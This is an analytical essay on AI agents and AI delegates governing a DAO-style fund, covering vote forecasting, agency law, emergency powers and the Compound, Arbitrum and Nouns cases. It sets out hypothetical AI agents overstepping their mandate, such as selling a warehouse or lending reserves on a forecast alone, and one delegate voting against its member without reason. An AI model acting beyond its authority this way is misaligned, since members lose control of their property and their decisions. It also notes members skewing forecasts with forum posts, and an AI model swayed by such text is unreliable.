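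Hall advises designers to have models look at what a proposal requires and discount claims about who supports it, much as McNollgast would have a court discount statements that carry no consequences for the speaker. The fund's agent needs the same protection when it forecasts votes. Otherwise, a member who wants it to buy the dollar token could write forum posts that get the model to predict a "yes" without persuading any other member.

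### A delegate for every member

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal AI agents that would learn from a user's past actions and vote in DAOs for that user. According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, he wanted to counter voter apathy, simplify governance and reduce dependence on large holders. BeTrueCore, which promotes a rival system, agrees about the problem but wants humans to cast the votes themselves and cryptography to protect those votes.

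Few such delegates seem to be in use. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) mentions the UOMI Network, where agents vote for token holders under rules set in advance on the blockchain. This arrangement resembles a standing order more than a model of someone's views. Hall reports that the blockchain project NEAR is building AI delegates for DAOs, and that JPMorgan is reportedly replacing its proxy advisers with an AI system for $7 trillion of client assets. JPMorgan has disclosed little about how the system will work. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five research systems for AI in DAO governance, including DAO-AI, and found that none had run in a working DAO with real stakes.

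In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Madeleine Mayhew and Piper Fleming also tested whether a delegate can learn one person's views. Thirty Stanford students voted on ten real shareholder proposals and later trained delegates, mostly by letting a small Claude model interview them. The delegates matched 62 percent of the students' votes, where coin flips would match about half. Two students' delegates matched all ten votes. One of these students had asked the model for the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told it to argue with him. Both ideas are sensible, but two successes are weak evidence that they improve a delegate's accuracy.

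Richer data about each person helps prediction. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans who had each answered hundreds of questions. The twins predicted individual answers with about 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent when measured against how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested six fine-tuned models on people's choices among policies from the programs of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro. It also included the kind of baseline that DAO-AI lacks, in this case a rule based only on a person's political orientation. The models beat that rule in 21 of 24 comparisons.

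Delegates can be quite inaccurate and still get the group's decision right, if their errors are random. Suppose the fund's 1,000 members hold equal stakes, 60 percent of them favor a proposal, and each delegate independently has a 62 percent chance of voting as its member would. The expected share of "yes" votes is

0.60 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.38 = 0.524

The majority shrinks from 60 percent to about 52 percent, but the result would reverse by chance only about 6 percent of the time. *Generative AI voting* (2026), which simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections, also found that models reproduce simple majority votes more consistently than complicated ballots.

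Errors in predicting individual votes don't cancel out when they lean the same way. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict the votes of 10,912 survey respondents in three US presidential elections, from profiles that included ideology, age, race, gender and education. In 2020 both models were right about 85 percent of the time. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was never off by more than 3.1 points on the overall Democratic share. Yet it underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points, and predicted a gap between men and women about three times the real one.

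Asking Claude the same question again did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of respondents. Instructing it not to under-represent voters' racial communities roughly doubled its largest error for a racial group. When Qi and colleagues left gender out of the profiles, however, Claude's largest gender error fell by 42 percent with no significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race made the errors for racial groups larger on average, so a fund could not assume that giving the model less information always helps.

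In the fund, a delegate that knows its member is retired might vote as a stereotypical retiree would. If the delegates shared a bias of three points toward "no", it would turn the 52.4 percent majority above into a defeat. If five people own most of the units, the vote depends on five delegates, which is too few for random errors to cancel out.

### What members would tell their delegates

Members also decide how much a delegate gets to know. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat this as a game between two members with equal influence. The AI starts with a guess about what people in general want. The more a member reveals, the closer that member's delegate moves from the guess to the member's real preference. The group's decision is the average of the two delegates' positions. Each member chooses how much to reveal in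 order to minimize

(*θ* − *T*)² + *c*(*α*)

Here *θ* is what the member wants, *T* is the group's decision, *α* is the share of the preference that the member reveals, and *c* measures the effort and loss of privacy involved in revealing it. Chen and colleagues assume that *c* would be infinite for a member who revealed everything, so nobody does.

Suppose the members are setting the limit on riskier assets for the fund's surplus. The AI's initial guess is 10 percent, and both members want 40. With the cost function from the paper's simulations, *c*(*α*) = −ln(1 − *α*), and distances in tens of percentage points, each member reveals two-thirds of their preference. Both delegates then ask for 30 percent, so the group gets 30 because each member saved effort by relying on the other to pull the average up.

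Now suppose the initial guess is 40 percent, one member wants 10, and the other wants 70. Each reveals eight-ninths, because each has to offset the other's influence. The result is 40, the average of their true preferences. So members who agree can get a less accurate result than members who conflict. Delegates may still be worthwhile when taking part in person is enough of a burden. In the first example, both members are better off with delegates if that burden exceeds about 2.1 on the same scale.

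In the model, members can withhold information but can't lie. Under averaging, though, a member who wants 40 percent and expects to get 30 has a reason to claim to want more. Majority votes on a single limit would weaken that incentive, because exaggerating doesn't move the median.

Members who reveal nothing are a bigger problem for the fund, because their delegates would vote according to the AI's initial guess. Holders of 70,000 units did not vote in January, and many of them might not train a delegate either. If delegates voted for all of them using the same model, turnout would rise to 100 percent, and the model's default opinion would outvote the 30,000 units whose owners had paid attention. *Generative AI voting* presents a more optimistic view of representing people who abstain, but its best results came from proportional methods, which divide a budget among groups of voters. Under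 the fund's majority rule, an untrained delegate should abstain, and its units should not count toward the quorum.

In *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, Droll, Kaushik and Messias propose keeping human delegates and using AI to match them with members who share their values. The software would also alert members when a delegate's votes depart from those values. They have not yet tested the idea, but it would keep a person answerable for each vote.

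### Why a forecast is not permission

Suppose better models remove all these errors, and the agent can predict the fund's votes with 99 percent accuracy. In February it predicts that the members would vote by a wide margin to lend half the reserve to local businesses. The January resolution still requires safe assets, and the loans are plainly not safe. The forecast is excellent evidence of what the members want, but the agent is not allowed to make the loans.

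A prediction of how members would vote can't replace the vote, just as a large lead in the polls doesn't put a candidate in office. Besides measuring opinion, a vote gives opponents notice and a chance to change people's minds, and the decision takes effect only after the timelock ends. Some members may not have an opinion until someone asks. Hall found that he and his students were often unsure what they thought about an issue, and sometimes felt they were letting Claude do the thinking for them.

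Agency law makes a similar distinction. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. A forecast can support that belief, but the communication has to come from the members. The past votes that the AI model learned from are communications too, but a vote to lend scholarship money communicates a decision only about scholarship money. The formal model of Xia and colleagues also treats an agent's AI model and its permissions as separate components, so a more accurate AI model does not by itself allow any new transaction.

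Errors also accumulate. If the agent takes ten unauthorized actions and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being what the members would have chosen, the chance that they wanted all ten is only 35 percent. (A published forecast might also sway the vote it predicts.)

Every agent has to forecast how the members would vote. Elhauge's method for filling gaps consists almost entirely of forecasting, and an agent that refuses to forecast has only its own taste for risk to guide it. Even leaving the deposit alone involves a guess that the members would tolerate it. So no rule should forbid the agent to forecast, but the need to forecast doesn't show that a forecast can widen the agent's mandate.

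The two positions differ in what happens when the forecast is wrong. Suppose the agent moves the deposit into treasury bills because it predicts that the members would prefer them, and in April they say they would rather have kept the deposit. The agent misjudged them but stayed within its mandate, because treasury bills are safe assets. If it had lent out half the reserve and the members had objected, its only justification would have been its own prediction. So the agent can ask whether it would be entitled to act even if its forecast were wrong, because if not, it is using the forecast in place of a vote.

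This test is hardest to apply when the mandate's limit is vague. It is unclear whether the dollar token is a "safe asset", so a forecast of how the members would vote on it would determine both what they prefer and what the agent may do. Elhauge would let the agent rely on the forecast for both. Under a stricter view, the agent would buy only assets that are safe on any reasonable reading and leave the token to a vote. The fund would lose little by this here, because it can buy treasury bills instead, but it would lose more if every available choice were doubtful.

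Members can authorize the agent to act on its forecasts. They could resolve, for example, that the agent may move up to 5 percent of the reserve whenever its published forecast gives the move a 90 percent chance of approval. The authority would come from the resolution, and the forecast would be a condition for using it, like the price limit in an order to a stockbroker.

The same reasoning applies to AI delegates. If each member has appointed one and the fund's rules count the delegates' ballots, the result is a decision of the fund, even if some delegates misjudge what their members want. If the agent runs the same thousand models on its own initiative, the result is only a poll, although the vote totals may be identical.

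The difference is the members' consent, so they need a practical way to withdraw it. In a second exercise in Hall's class, the delegates traded votes on three proposals while the students watched but could not overrule them. One delegate voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A fund that lets delegates vote between its quarterly meetings should tell members how their delegates have voted and let them change those votes before the result takes effect.

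## Acting, waiting or calling a vote

The fund's agent may move the deposit from the troubled bank into treasury bills in February without a vote, because treasury bills are safe assets under any interpretation. In other cases, no useful option is clearly authorized. Suppose the fund also owns a warehouse where some members store goods, and a standing resolution requires the agent to "maintain" it. On March 1 a flood damages the building. A developer offers to buy it as it stands, at a price the agent doesn't expect to see again, and the offer lasts seven days. Even if the rules allow a special vote, it would take nine days, including two for the timelock.

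### What an agent may do without asking

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which sets the scope of an agent's authority. The agent may do what the principal's instructions state or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A driver delivering a package across the country may buy gasoline on the way, even if the instructions don't mention it. By the same reasoning, the fund's agent may hire pumps, cover the roof and pay a guard.

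The agent must read its instructions as a reasonable person in its position would, knowing what it knows at the time. An instruction to "maintain" a building therefore permits more after a flood than before it, but not everything that might help. In a 2018 case cited in the casebook, the court held that a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's admission papers. Selling a building is at least as far from maintaining it as signing that agreement was from tax and estate planning.

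Changed circumstances can also reduce an agent's authority. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), authority ends once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". If a resolution had told the agent to add $10,000 to the bank deposit every month, the agent should stop when the bank reports its losses. So a well-founded forecast that the members would now object can end the agent's authority, although a forecast that they would approve can't create any.

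The third *Restatement* has no separate section on emergencies and leaves them to the test of reasonable understanding. Older law is more explicit. *Cal. Civ. Code § 2320*, which dates from 1872, lets an agent disobey instructions when this is clearly in the principal's interest and "there is not time to communicate with the principal". *Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, from a business law textbook, applies a similar rule in unforeseen circumstances when the agent cannot practicably reach the principal. Putney, in *Section 52 Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, adds that the agent has a duty to act in such cases, and that the extra authority "ends with the emergency".

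These rules suit a ship's captain who has lost contact with the owner, but they are dangerous for a group that votes four times a year. The agent can almost never reach the group in time, so if being out of reach were enough, it would have emergency powers for most of the year. The other conditions must therefore limit the agent: the event must be one the members did not plan for, and the step must clearly protect them from a serious loss. Pumping out the warehouse meets these conditions. Selling it might avoid a loss, but it would also end the members' use of the building, and they would want to vote on whether that is in their interest.

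(Strictly speaking, the *Restatement*'s official comments classify a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it and not as an agent. The agent in law would probably be the officer or company that runs the AI system. The tests are still a sensible guide to what the system should do.)

### Approval after the fact

An agent that has acted without authority can ask for ratification, which binds the principal as if the agent had been authorized all along. Deborah DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the principal must know all the material facts and approve the particular act, and that ambiguity counts against approval. In one case she describes, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then collected $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that he had ratified the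 settlement by doing so, but the court refused to conclude that without more evidence, because the papers he signed did not mention it.

The fund can ratify only by a vote, since the silence of a thousand people is weak evidence of consent. Even a vote in April might not be a free choice. If the agent has sold the warehouse and the developer has demolished it, members may approve the sale only because the alternative is a lawsuit. DeMott notes that a principal may ratify to avoid a greater loss, without accepting everything the agent did, and that the law therefore tends to reduce the effect of ratification on claims between principal and agent. The fund could similarly ask members separately whether to honor the sale and whether the agent was right to make it. An agent that learns from past votes should learn from the answer to the second question.

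The members may be unable to refuse a contract that exceeds their agent's limits. An agent can bind its principal through apparent authority, which exists when something the principal communicated leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a lawyer's commentary on the draft Delaware statute, argues that this doctrine would probably bind an AI-managed company to a contract beyond its agent's internal limits if the other side couldn't have known about those limits. If the fund has publicly announced that its agent manages its property, it should also publish what the agent may not sell.

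### How governments behave before an election

Governments face a similar gap between a parliament's dissolution and the arrival of the next government. Under Australia's caretaker conventions, ordinary administration continues during this period, but the government avoids significant appointments, large contracts, and major policy decisions that would bind its successor. Britain's *Cabinet Manual* (2011) describes similar restraint, unless delay would harm the national interest or waste public money. If a decision can't wait, the manual suggests a temporary arrangement or consultation with the opposition. Courts don't enforce these conventions, and governments follow them out of habit and fear of criticism.

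Waiting can do damage too. After New Zealand's election of July 14, 1984, the defeated prime minister, Robert Muldoon, refused the incoming government's request to devalue the currency. Investors expected a devaluation, and the central bank had to suspend currency trading. Muldoon gave way within days. New Zealand's convention now requires an outgoing government to follow the incoming one's wishes on urgent matters once the result is clear. The fund has a similar interval in the two-day timelock after a vote, when the new resolution is not yet in force but the agent already knows what the members decided. During the timelock, the agent should not start anything that the resolution will forbid.

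The fund can't fully copy these conventions, because a government is a caretaker for a few weeks and the agent is between votes nearly all the time. An agent that always acted as a caretaker would let a warehouse fall into disrepair. The preference for temporary arrangements still applies, and so does the idea that restraint should increase as a vote approaches. Postponing a large contract for three days does little harm, while a three-month delay may do a lot.

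### A rule for acting or waiting

Let *p* be the chance that the members would approve the step if someone could ask them beforehand. Let *L* be what they lose if the agent waits and they would have approved, and *H* the harm if the agent acts and they would not have. The agent should act if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is that from acting. The rule assumes that waiting is harmless if members would have refused, and that acting is harmless if they would have agreed.

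For the warehouse, suppose the agent puts *p* at 0.9. If the members would want to sell, missing the offer costs them *L* = $1.1 million. If they would want to keep the building, selling it costs them *H* = $2 million, because the fund would have to find and equip another one. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.9 × $1.1 million = $990,000, and selling has an expected cost of 0.1 × $2 million = $200,000. Under the rule, the agent should sell, as it should for any *p* above *H* / (*L* + *H*), which is about 65 percent.

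The word "beforehand" in the definition matters because members are more likely to approve the sale once the warehouse is gone, for the reasons DeMott gives. An agent that used the chance of later ratification as its *p* would count the pressure it had created as support.

### Why the rule needs limits

A 65 percent chance of approval is a weak reason to sell a building that the members told the agent to maintain. The rule has no term for whether the agent is allowed to act, and it doesn't require much urgency, so an agent that trusted its forecasts would hardly ever need a vote. With *p* at 0.99, the agent would risk $50,000 of harm to save $1,000, because the expected saving of $990 is more than the expected harm of $500.

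The agent also supplies every number in this calculation. On close votes, the agent that Capponi and colleagues tested matched the result only a little more than half the time. If the true chance of approval for the sale is 0.6 rather than 0.9, the expected cost of waiting falls to $660,000, the expected cost of selling rises to $800,000, and the agent should wait. Such errors don't cancel out over many decisions, because the agent acts when its estimate is high, which selects for overestimates. *L* also depends on the developer's claim that the offer will expire, so a buyer who knows the rule has good reason to invent a deadline.

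The agent's best option is to look for a step that the members can undo. For example, the developer might agree to a contract that takes effect only if the members approve it in April, and charge $50,000 for waiting.

| Choice | Cost if members would approve the sale (0.9) | Cost if they would not (0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $1,100,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Sell now | $0 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
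| Sell only if the members approve | $50,000 | $50,000 | **$50,000** |

The conditional contract is the best choice for any *p* from 5 to 97 percent, so the agent hardly needs a forecast and nobody has to trust one.

The agent still needs permission to spend the $50,000, and the members should give it in advance. A standing rule could let the agent spend up to that amount between votes to protect the fund's property or keep an option open, if it publishes its reasons within a day. The members could then decide calmly how much to spend in an emergency, with no developer waiting. Under section 2.02, the agent would have actual authority and would not need ratification.

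Emergency steps should also expire. If the agent rents temporary storage for the members' goods, the lease should end soon after the April vote unless the members extend it. Otherwise a temporary measure becomes permanent because nobody organized a vote against it, and the agent has in effect made policy.

Under these limits, the formula only helps the agent choose among steps it is already allowed to take. If the developer insists on an outright sale, the agent has to let the offer go, which by the agent's own estimates leaves the fund $790,000 worse off on average than selling would. Members who find that loss too large can vote to give the agent the power to sell at or above a minimum price.

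### Compound, where nobody could stop the payments

Compound, the lending service whose voting procedure many DAOs copied, had no emergency power of this kind in 2021. Compound (2021) reported in its newsletter that Proposal 62 passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on September 29. The proposal changed how the service distributed its token, COMP, to reward users, but a bug in the code let some of them claim far more than intended.

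Robert Leshner, founder of the company that built Compound, said there were no controls to turn off the payments and that any change took seven days. He put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. That estimate proved too low because someone triggered a transfer that exposed another $68.8 million while holders waited for a fix, as Drage (2021) reported in *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug*.

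Within hours of the bug's discovery, a member submitted Proposal 63 to suspend all COMP rewards. It won 87 percent of the votes, but its author canceled it on October 6 because it would have broken other companies' software that collected rewards automatically. Proposal 64 avoided that problem and took effect on October 8, nine days after the bug. By October 14, users had returned 163,000 COMP, and about 200,000 were still missing.

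A power to pause the payments would have met all the limits above. Nobody had voted for the overpayments, and the service could have paid legitimate rewards later. But Proposal 63 shows that a pause can also cause harm, and that a hasty remedy can be a bad one even with 87 percent support. The power would have to be narrow enough to stop the faulty payments and leave the rest running.

Tally, a newsletter on DAO governance, discussed two ways to move faster. A small committee can bypass the normal procedure, as at the lender Aave, or a special type of proposal can have a shorter delay but need a larger majority. Both weaken the protection of a timelock. An attacker can also use a fast procedure, as happened at the DAO Beanstalk in 2022.

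### Arbitrum's foundation, which moved the money first

Arbitrum is a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, and holders of its token, ARB, govern it through a DAO. The DAO's first vote, from March 27 to April 3, 2023, was on *AIP-1*, a proposal that combined a constitution, a security council, the voting process, and 750 million ARB (worth nearly $1 billion) for the Arbitrum Foundation, which carries out the DAO's decisions.

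The proposal stated that these tokens "will be transferred", but the research group L2BEAT pointed out in the forum debate that they had already moved on March 16. The Block's *Arbitrum sells tokens amid 77% disapproval, claims DAO governance 'working as intended'* (2023) reported that the foundation had also lent 40 million of them to a trading firm and sold 10 million for operating costs before the vote ended. The foundation now called the vote a "ratification". Camelot, the fifth-largest delegate, thought the amount was fair but objected to this change of label in *AIP-1*, the forum thread on the proposal. It abstained because it did not consider a vote that changed nothing to be a real vote.

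The foundation defended itself by calling the situation a "chicken and egg problem", since someone has to set up a DAO before the DAO can vote. It also argued that a grants budget would spare holders from voting on every application. These arguments justify some early spending, but the proposal put the setup costs at $3.5 million, less than half a percent of what the foundation had taken. No emergency prevented it from moving only a few million dollars' worth and asking holders about the rest.

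Holders rejected the proposal, with 76.7 percent of the votes against and 12.5 percent in favor. By DeMott's standard, even a "yes" would have been a poor ratification, because holders had little information about the foundation's spending and had to accept or reject unrelated items together. They also didn't know what a "no" would do, which a member asked about in *Clarity around the ratification of AIP-1*. L2BEAT concluded that the result didn't affect the DAO's structure, because the DAO's founding documents already relied on AIP-1, but that the foundation still needed the DAO's approval to spend the tokens.

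Arbitrum agreed on April 3 to split the proposal and hold new votes (The Block, *Arbitrum to break up $1 billion proposal after backlash*, 2023). A revised set of governance rules passed, but a proposal to return 700 million ARB to the treasury failed, according to the forum's list of related proposals (Arbitrum, *AIP-1*, 2023). Blockworks Research, which had voted against AIP-1, warned that returning the money would hamper the foundation for two or three months. Voters may have kept the arrangement because undoing it had become disruptive, so the failed proposal doesn't show that they fully approved of the transfer.

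### A council that froze stolen money

Arbitrum's security council has used emergency powers in a more defensible way. It has twelve members, and nine of them together can change the network's software immediately. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from Kelp DAO, another crypto service, and left part of it on Arbitrum. The council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million, as The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported at 12:26 a.m. Eastern time on April 21. (The council's own notice gives a time 23 hours later, apparently by mistake.)

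According to the notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly changed a contract on Ethereum so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name, moved the ether to an address that nobody controls, and restored the original contract. Only a DAO vote can release the ether.

The act-or-wait rule supports this freeze. The members would almost certainly have approved, a delay would probably have let the thief move the money, and a mistaken freeze would have kept an innocent owner from using the money only until a vote returned it. The council also had at least partial authority in advance, since the DAO's rules specified who could act and how many signatures they needed. But as several members complained in replies to the notice, no published criteria specified when the council could act. One of them pointed out that the council could use the same technique to impersonate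 any address, for any purpose.

The council has since used its powers in different circumstances. In May it repaired a flaw in the DAO's voting software, although "no funds were ever at risk", according to a second notice titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The repair came more than two and a half days after the first warning, far sooner than an ordinary vote would have allowed. On October 30 the council froze 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB that thieves had stolen from the exchange Binance. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, valued these assets at $30 million.

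Undoing a freeze takes much longer than imposing one. On November 5 Binance asked the DAO to return the assets and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). Three Binance companies offered to cover, without limit, any claims against the foundation, the network's developer, and the council's members. In December, CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported 160.6 million ARB in favor, enough to meet the quorum of 150 million. A large exchange can tolerate a seven-week wait, but the same delay could ruin a small business whose money the council had frozen by mistake.

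Unlike the warehouse case, the council's freezes involved outsiders' money and have no expiry date. *L* and *H* count only members' gains and losses, so an agent with power over other people's property should add those people's losses to *H*. There is good reason for the freezes not to expire, since a lapse would return the money to the thief. A fund that grants an agent such a power could instead set a date by which members must vote on each freeze, and decide beforehand who holds the money if that vote misses its quorum. It could also adopt the council's best safeguard and require several people to sign before the agent can freeze anything.

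### Choosing the reading that makes members decide

When a question is not urgent and the agent has little idea what the members want, it could choose the reading slightly more likely to please them or the one more likely to make them vote. Elhauge calls a rule that favors the second reading a preference-eliciting default rule. A court that follows such a rule deliberately departs from its best guess about the legislature's wishes, because a clear answer from the legislature is worth more than a weak guess.

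Elhauge's example is *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a 2006 case in which the US Supreme Court read unclear statutes in favor of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The prisoners had no political influence, so if the Court had ruled against them, Congress would probably have done nothing, whatever it thought. The ruling in their favor made Congress pass a new law within months, which made its position clear. Elhauge gives the same explanation for the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in favor of the accused. Prosecutors can get a legislature to reverse such a reading much more easily than defendants could get it to reverse a reading against them.

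Suppose the fund's rules reimburse "reasonable travel" for its officers, and the agent has to decide whether this includes business-class flights. It thinks there is a 55 percent chance that members would pay for them. If it pays and the members would object, the cost to each member is a few dollars, and the chance that anyone organizes a vote is perhaps 10 percent. If it refuses and the members would have paid, the officers, who know how to get a proposal onto the ballot, will do so with a chance of perhaps 80 percent. The chance that a wrong reading survives is then:

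- if the agent pays, 0.45 × 0.90 = 40.5 percent
- if the agent refuses, 0.55 × 0.20 = 11 percent.

So the agent should refuse, although the members would probably rather pay. Elhauge (2002) argues in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* that this works only under limited conditions. The estimate of what members want must be weak. In the example, refusing stops being the better choice once the agent is more than about 82 percent sure that they would pay. One reading must also be much more likely than the other to produce a response. If members were equally likely to correct either mistake, refusing in order to provoke a correction would have no advantage over acting on a best guess. Elhauge therefore wants courts to estimate the current legislature's preferences first, then the enactors', and only then consider eliciting an answer.

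The harm in the meantime must also be small. For example, an officer who flies economy until April can claim the difference later, but the agent should not leave the warehouse flooded to get the members' attention.

Votes also use up that attention. If each of the fund's 1,000 members spends ten minutes on the travel question, the total is about 167 hours. At $30 an hour that is $5,000, which may be more than the flights cost. Members who face many small questions may stop voting, and an important vote can then miss the 20 percent quorum. Arbitrum's foundation was right that voter fatigue is a real problem, even though it used the point to justify a budget of nearly $1 billion. The agent can reduce this fatigue by saving small questions for the quarterly ballot, but it should list them separately, because combining them into one proposal would repeat the mistake of AIP-1.

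If the fund lets its agent put questions on that ballot, the agent will seldom need to choose a reading to provoke a vote. Members can then correct either mistake with about the same effort, so the agent should follow the reading they probably prefer and ask them about it in April. Judges have to rely on provocative readings because they can't introduce a bill in Congress.

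## Protecting members who are outvoted

Most outvoted members have lost a vote but have not been wronged. Holders of 12,000 units opposed the "safe assets" resolution in January. They still own as much of the fund as before, receive the same payout per unit as the winners, and can try to repeal the resolution in April. The agent owes them the same care as everyone else, but it should not run 40 percent of the reserve the way they wanted, because that would partly undo the result of the vote.

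Other minorities lose something that belonged to them. A majority could vote to pay the next dividend only on its own units, or to cancel the units of a member it dislikes. The majority gains what the minority loses, so even a lopsided vote is poor evidence that the transfer is good for the fund.

The wording of a resolution may hide whom it affects. A rule that cancels "all units bought in the last week of March" sounds general but may apply to only one person. The agent should look at who loses and whether they were entitled to what they lose. If the members vote to end free storage at the warehouse, the 40 members who use it lose a convenience, unless the standing rules promised them storage until 2030, in which case they lose a right.

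### Harm that nobody voted for

A minority can also suffer from a choice the agent makes alone. Suppose that after the flood the agent has to clear the warehouse's ground floor, which holds $30,000 worth of goods belonging to the 40 members. Moving the goods would cost the fund $40,000, and throwing them out would cost it nothing.

Throwing the goods out would lose $30,000 and moving them would cost $40,000, so an agent that only adds up losses would throw them out. But that would cost 40 members $750 each, while moving the goods would cost 40 cents per unit across the whole fund. Forecasting the vote would not help the 40, since the other 960 members might approve a plan that costs them nothing.

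If the agent throws the goods out and the fund pays for them, the cost is 30 cents per unit, which is cheaper than moving them, and nobody loses $750. Trust law supports this approach because it requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to treat them impartially. The fund's standing rules should therefore let the agent compensate a few members when it has to sacrifice their property for the rest.

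### Asking for more than a majority

The simplest way to protect outvoted members is to require a larger majority. If the fund had required two-thirds of the votes cast, the January resolution, which received 60 percent, would have failed. But at January's turnout, holders of just over 10,000 units, a tenth of the fund, could then block any resolution, and some of them might demand a favor in return for their consent.

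A supermajority requirement also protects whatever is already in place, even if it is unfair. Members with a bare majority could pass a rule that favors them and require 80 percent to repeal it. A fund can prevent this by requiring the same share of votes to adopt such a rule as to repeal it. It can also limit the higher threshold to decisions that take something from particular members.

Delaware uses a high threshold in this targeted way. The Delaware Code's *Business combinations with interested stockholders* (2022) generally bars a company from merging with a large new shareholder for three years unless the board approved in advance, the buyer ended up with at least 85 percent of the voting shares in the purchase that made it a large shareholder, or the board and two-thirds of the other shares approve later. This stops a buyer from taking control and then forcing the remaining owners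 into a bad merger. It can also deter a buyer who would have paid everyone well, which helps directors who are afraid of losing their jobs.

Some rights can be protected from ordinary votes. The fund's rules could forbid any resolution that cancels a member's units, removes their votes, or pays some units less than others, unless the affected members agree. (Delaware gives a class of shares its own vote on charter amendments that would worsen that class's rights.) This leaves the majority less flexibility. If a thief gets hold of 4,000 units, the fund can't take them back unless the rules include an exception for theft. Founders can also abuse these protections by extending them to their own fees. And in a DAO, anyone who can replace the software can also remove the right, as Juno's holders showed in 2022.

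### Leaving with a share of the assets

Members who can't stop a decision might still be able to escape it. Delaware shareholders who object to a merger can often ask a court to appraise their shares and order the company to pay them the fair value in cash. They must demand this in writing before the vote, not vote for the merger, and hold their shares until it takes effect. Someone must then petition the court within 120 days.

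Litigation is too expensive for most small shareholders. It suited hedge funds better, and some bought shares after a merger was announced just to sue for a higher price. Delaware's courts have since given more weight to the deal price, which makes the tactic less profitable.

Moloch, a DAO that began funding Ethereum projects in 2019, used a fixed formula instead of a court. A member could "ragequit", which meant destroying their shares and taking the same fraction of the treasury. After each vote, objectors had a grace period in which to leave before the DAO spent the money. Members who had voted yes had to stay until the proposal took effect, so they could not approve spending and then avoid paying their share.

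Paying out members who leave is harder when the assets are not cash. Suppose the fund owns $4 million in treasury bills, plus a warehouse and loans recorded on its books at $6 million. Each of the 100,000 units is worth $100. Holders of 30,000 units leave with $3 million in cash. The remaining units are still worth $100 on paper, but the fund has only $1 million left for emergencies.

If the warehouse and loans are really worth $4 million, the leavers received $100 for units worth $80. The members who stay are left with assets worth $5 million, or about $71 per unit. Anyone who suspects an inflated valuation therefore has a reason to leave early, even if they don't object to the vote.

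In September 2023 a much larger exit took place at Nouns, a DAO whose members hold digital collectibles also called Nouns. Its new rules let holders of 20 percent of the Nouns start a "fork", a separate DAO that took its share of a treasury of 30,620 ether, about $50 million, as CoinDesk (2023) reported. The fork's leaders objected to the DAO's spending. One longtime participant had expected 30 to 40 percent of the treasury to leave, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days*. ChainCatcher's *All DAO organizations are either forking or on the path to forking* reported that 472 of the 846 Nouns joined the fork, which took $27.3 million.

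Few of the holders who joined the fork wanted a new DAO. The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork* reported that within three days, holders had cashed out over 60 percent of the forked Nouns for nearly $50,000 each. Traders had bought Nouns for months in the hope of cashing out this way, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Nouns DAO fractures in 27 million split*. The right to fork was meant for minorities, but the holders of 56 percent of the Nouns used it to take out more than half the money. The totals don't show how many of those holders were unhappy members and how many were traders.

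Moloch avoided this trade because its members could not sell their shares. A fund with tradable units could limit the exit right to units that a member already held when the disputed proposal appeared. Buyers would then pay a little less for units during a dispute, but that is a small drawback compared with letting traders draw on the reserve.

The threat of exit also restrains a majority before it acts, though not reliably. A month after the fork, someone proposed forcing Nouns to keep spending its treasury. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again* reported that holders of 62 more Nouns had joined a second fork.

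### A veto for people who have no vote

A group's decisions can also hurt people outside it. Lido pools customers' ether and stakes it, which means locking it up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. Customers receive a token called stETH for their deposits, but only holders of a different token, LDO, can propose and pass changes to the service.

Lido's "dual governance" lets the customers object, in these steps:

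1. After LDO holders approve a proposal, it normally waits three days before anyone can execute it.
2. If customers lock up 1 percent of all stETH in a special contract, the wait grows to between 5 and 45 days, depending on how much they lock.
3. At 10 percent, a "rage quit" begins, and nobody can execute any proposal until the objectors have withdrawn their ether.

Lido's *Dual Governance* explains that such long delays are needed because Ethereum processes withdrawals through a single queue, so a mass exit can take weeks or months. A three-day warning would be useless to most customers. LDO holders cannot alter the contract that holds the objectors' tokens.

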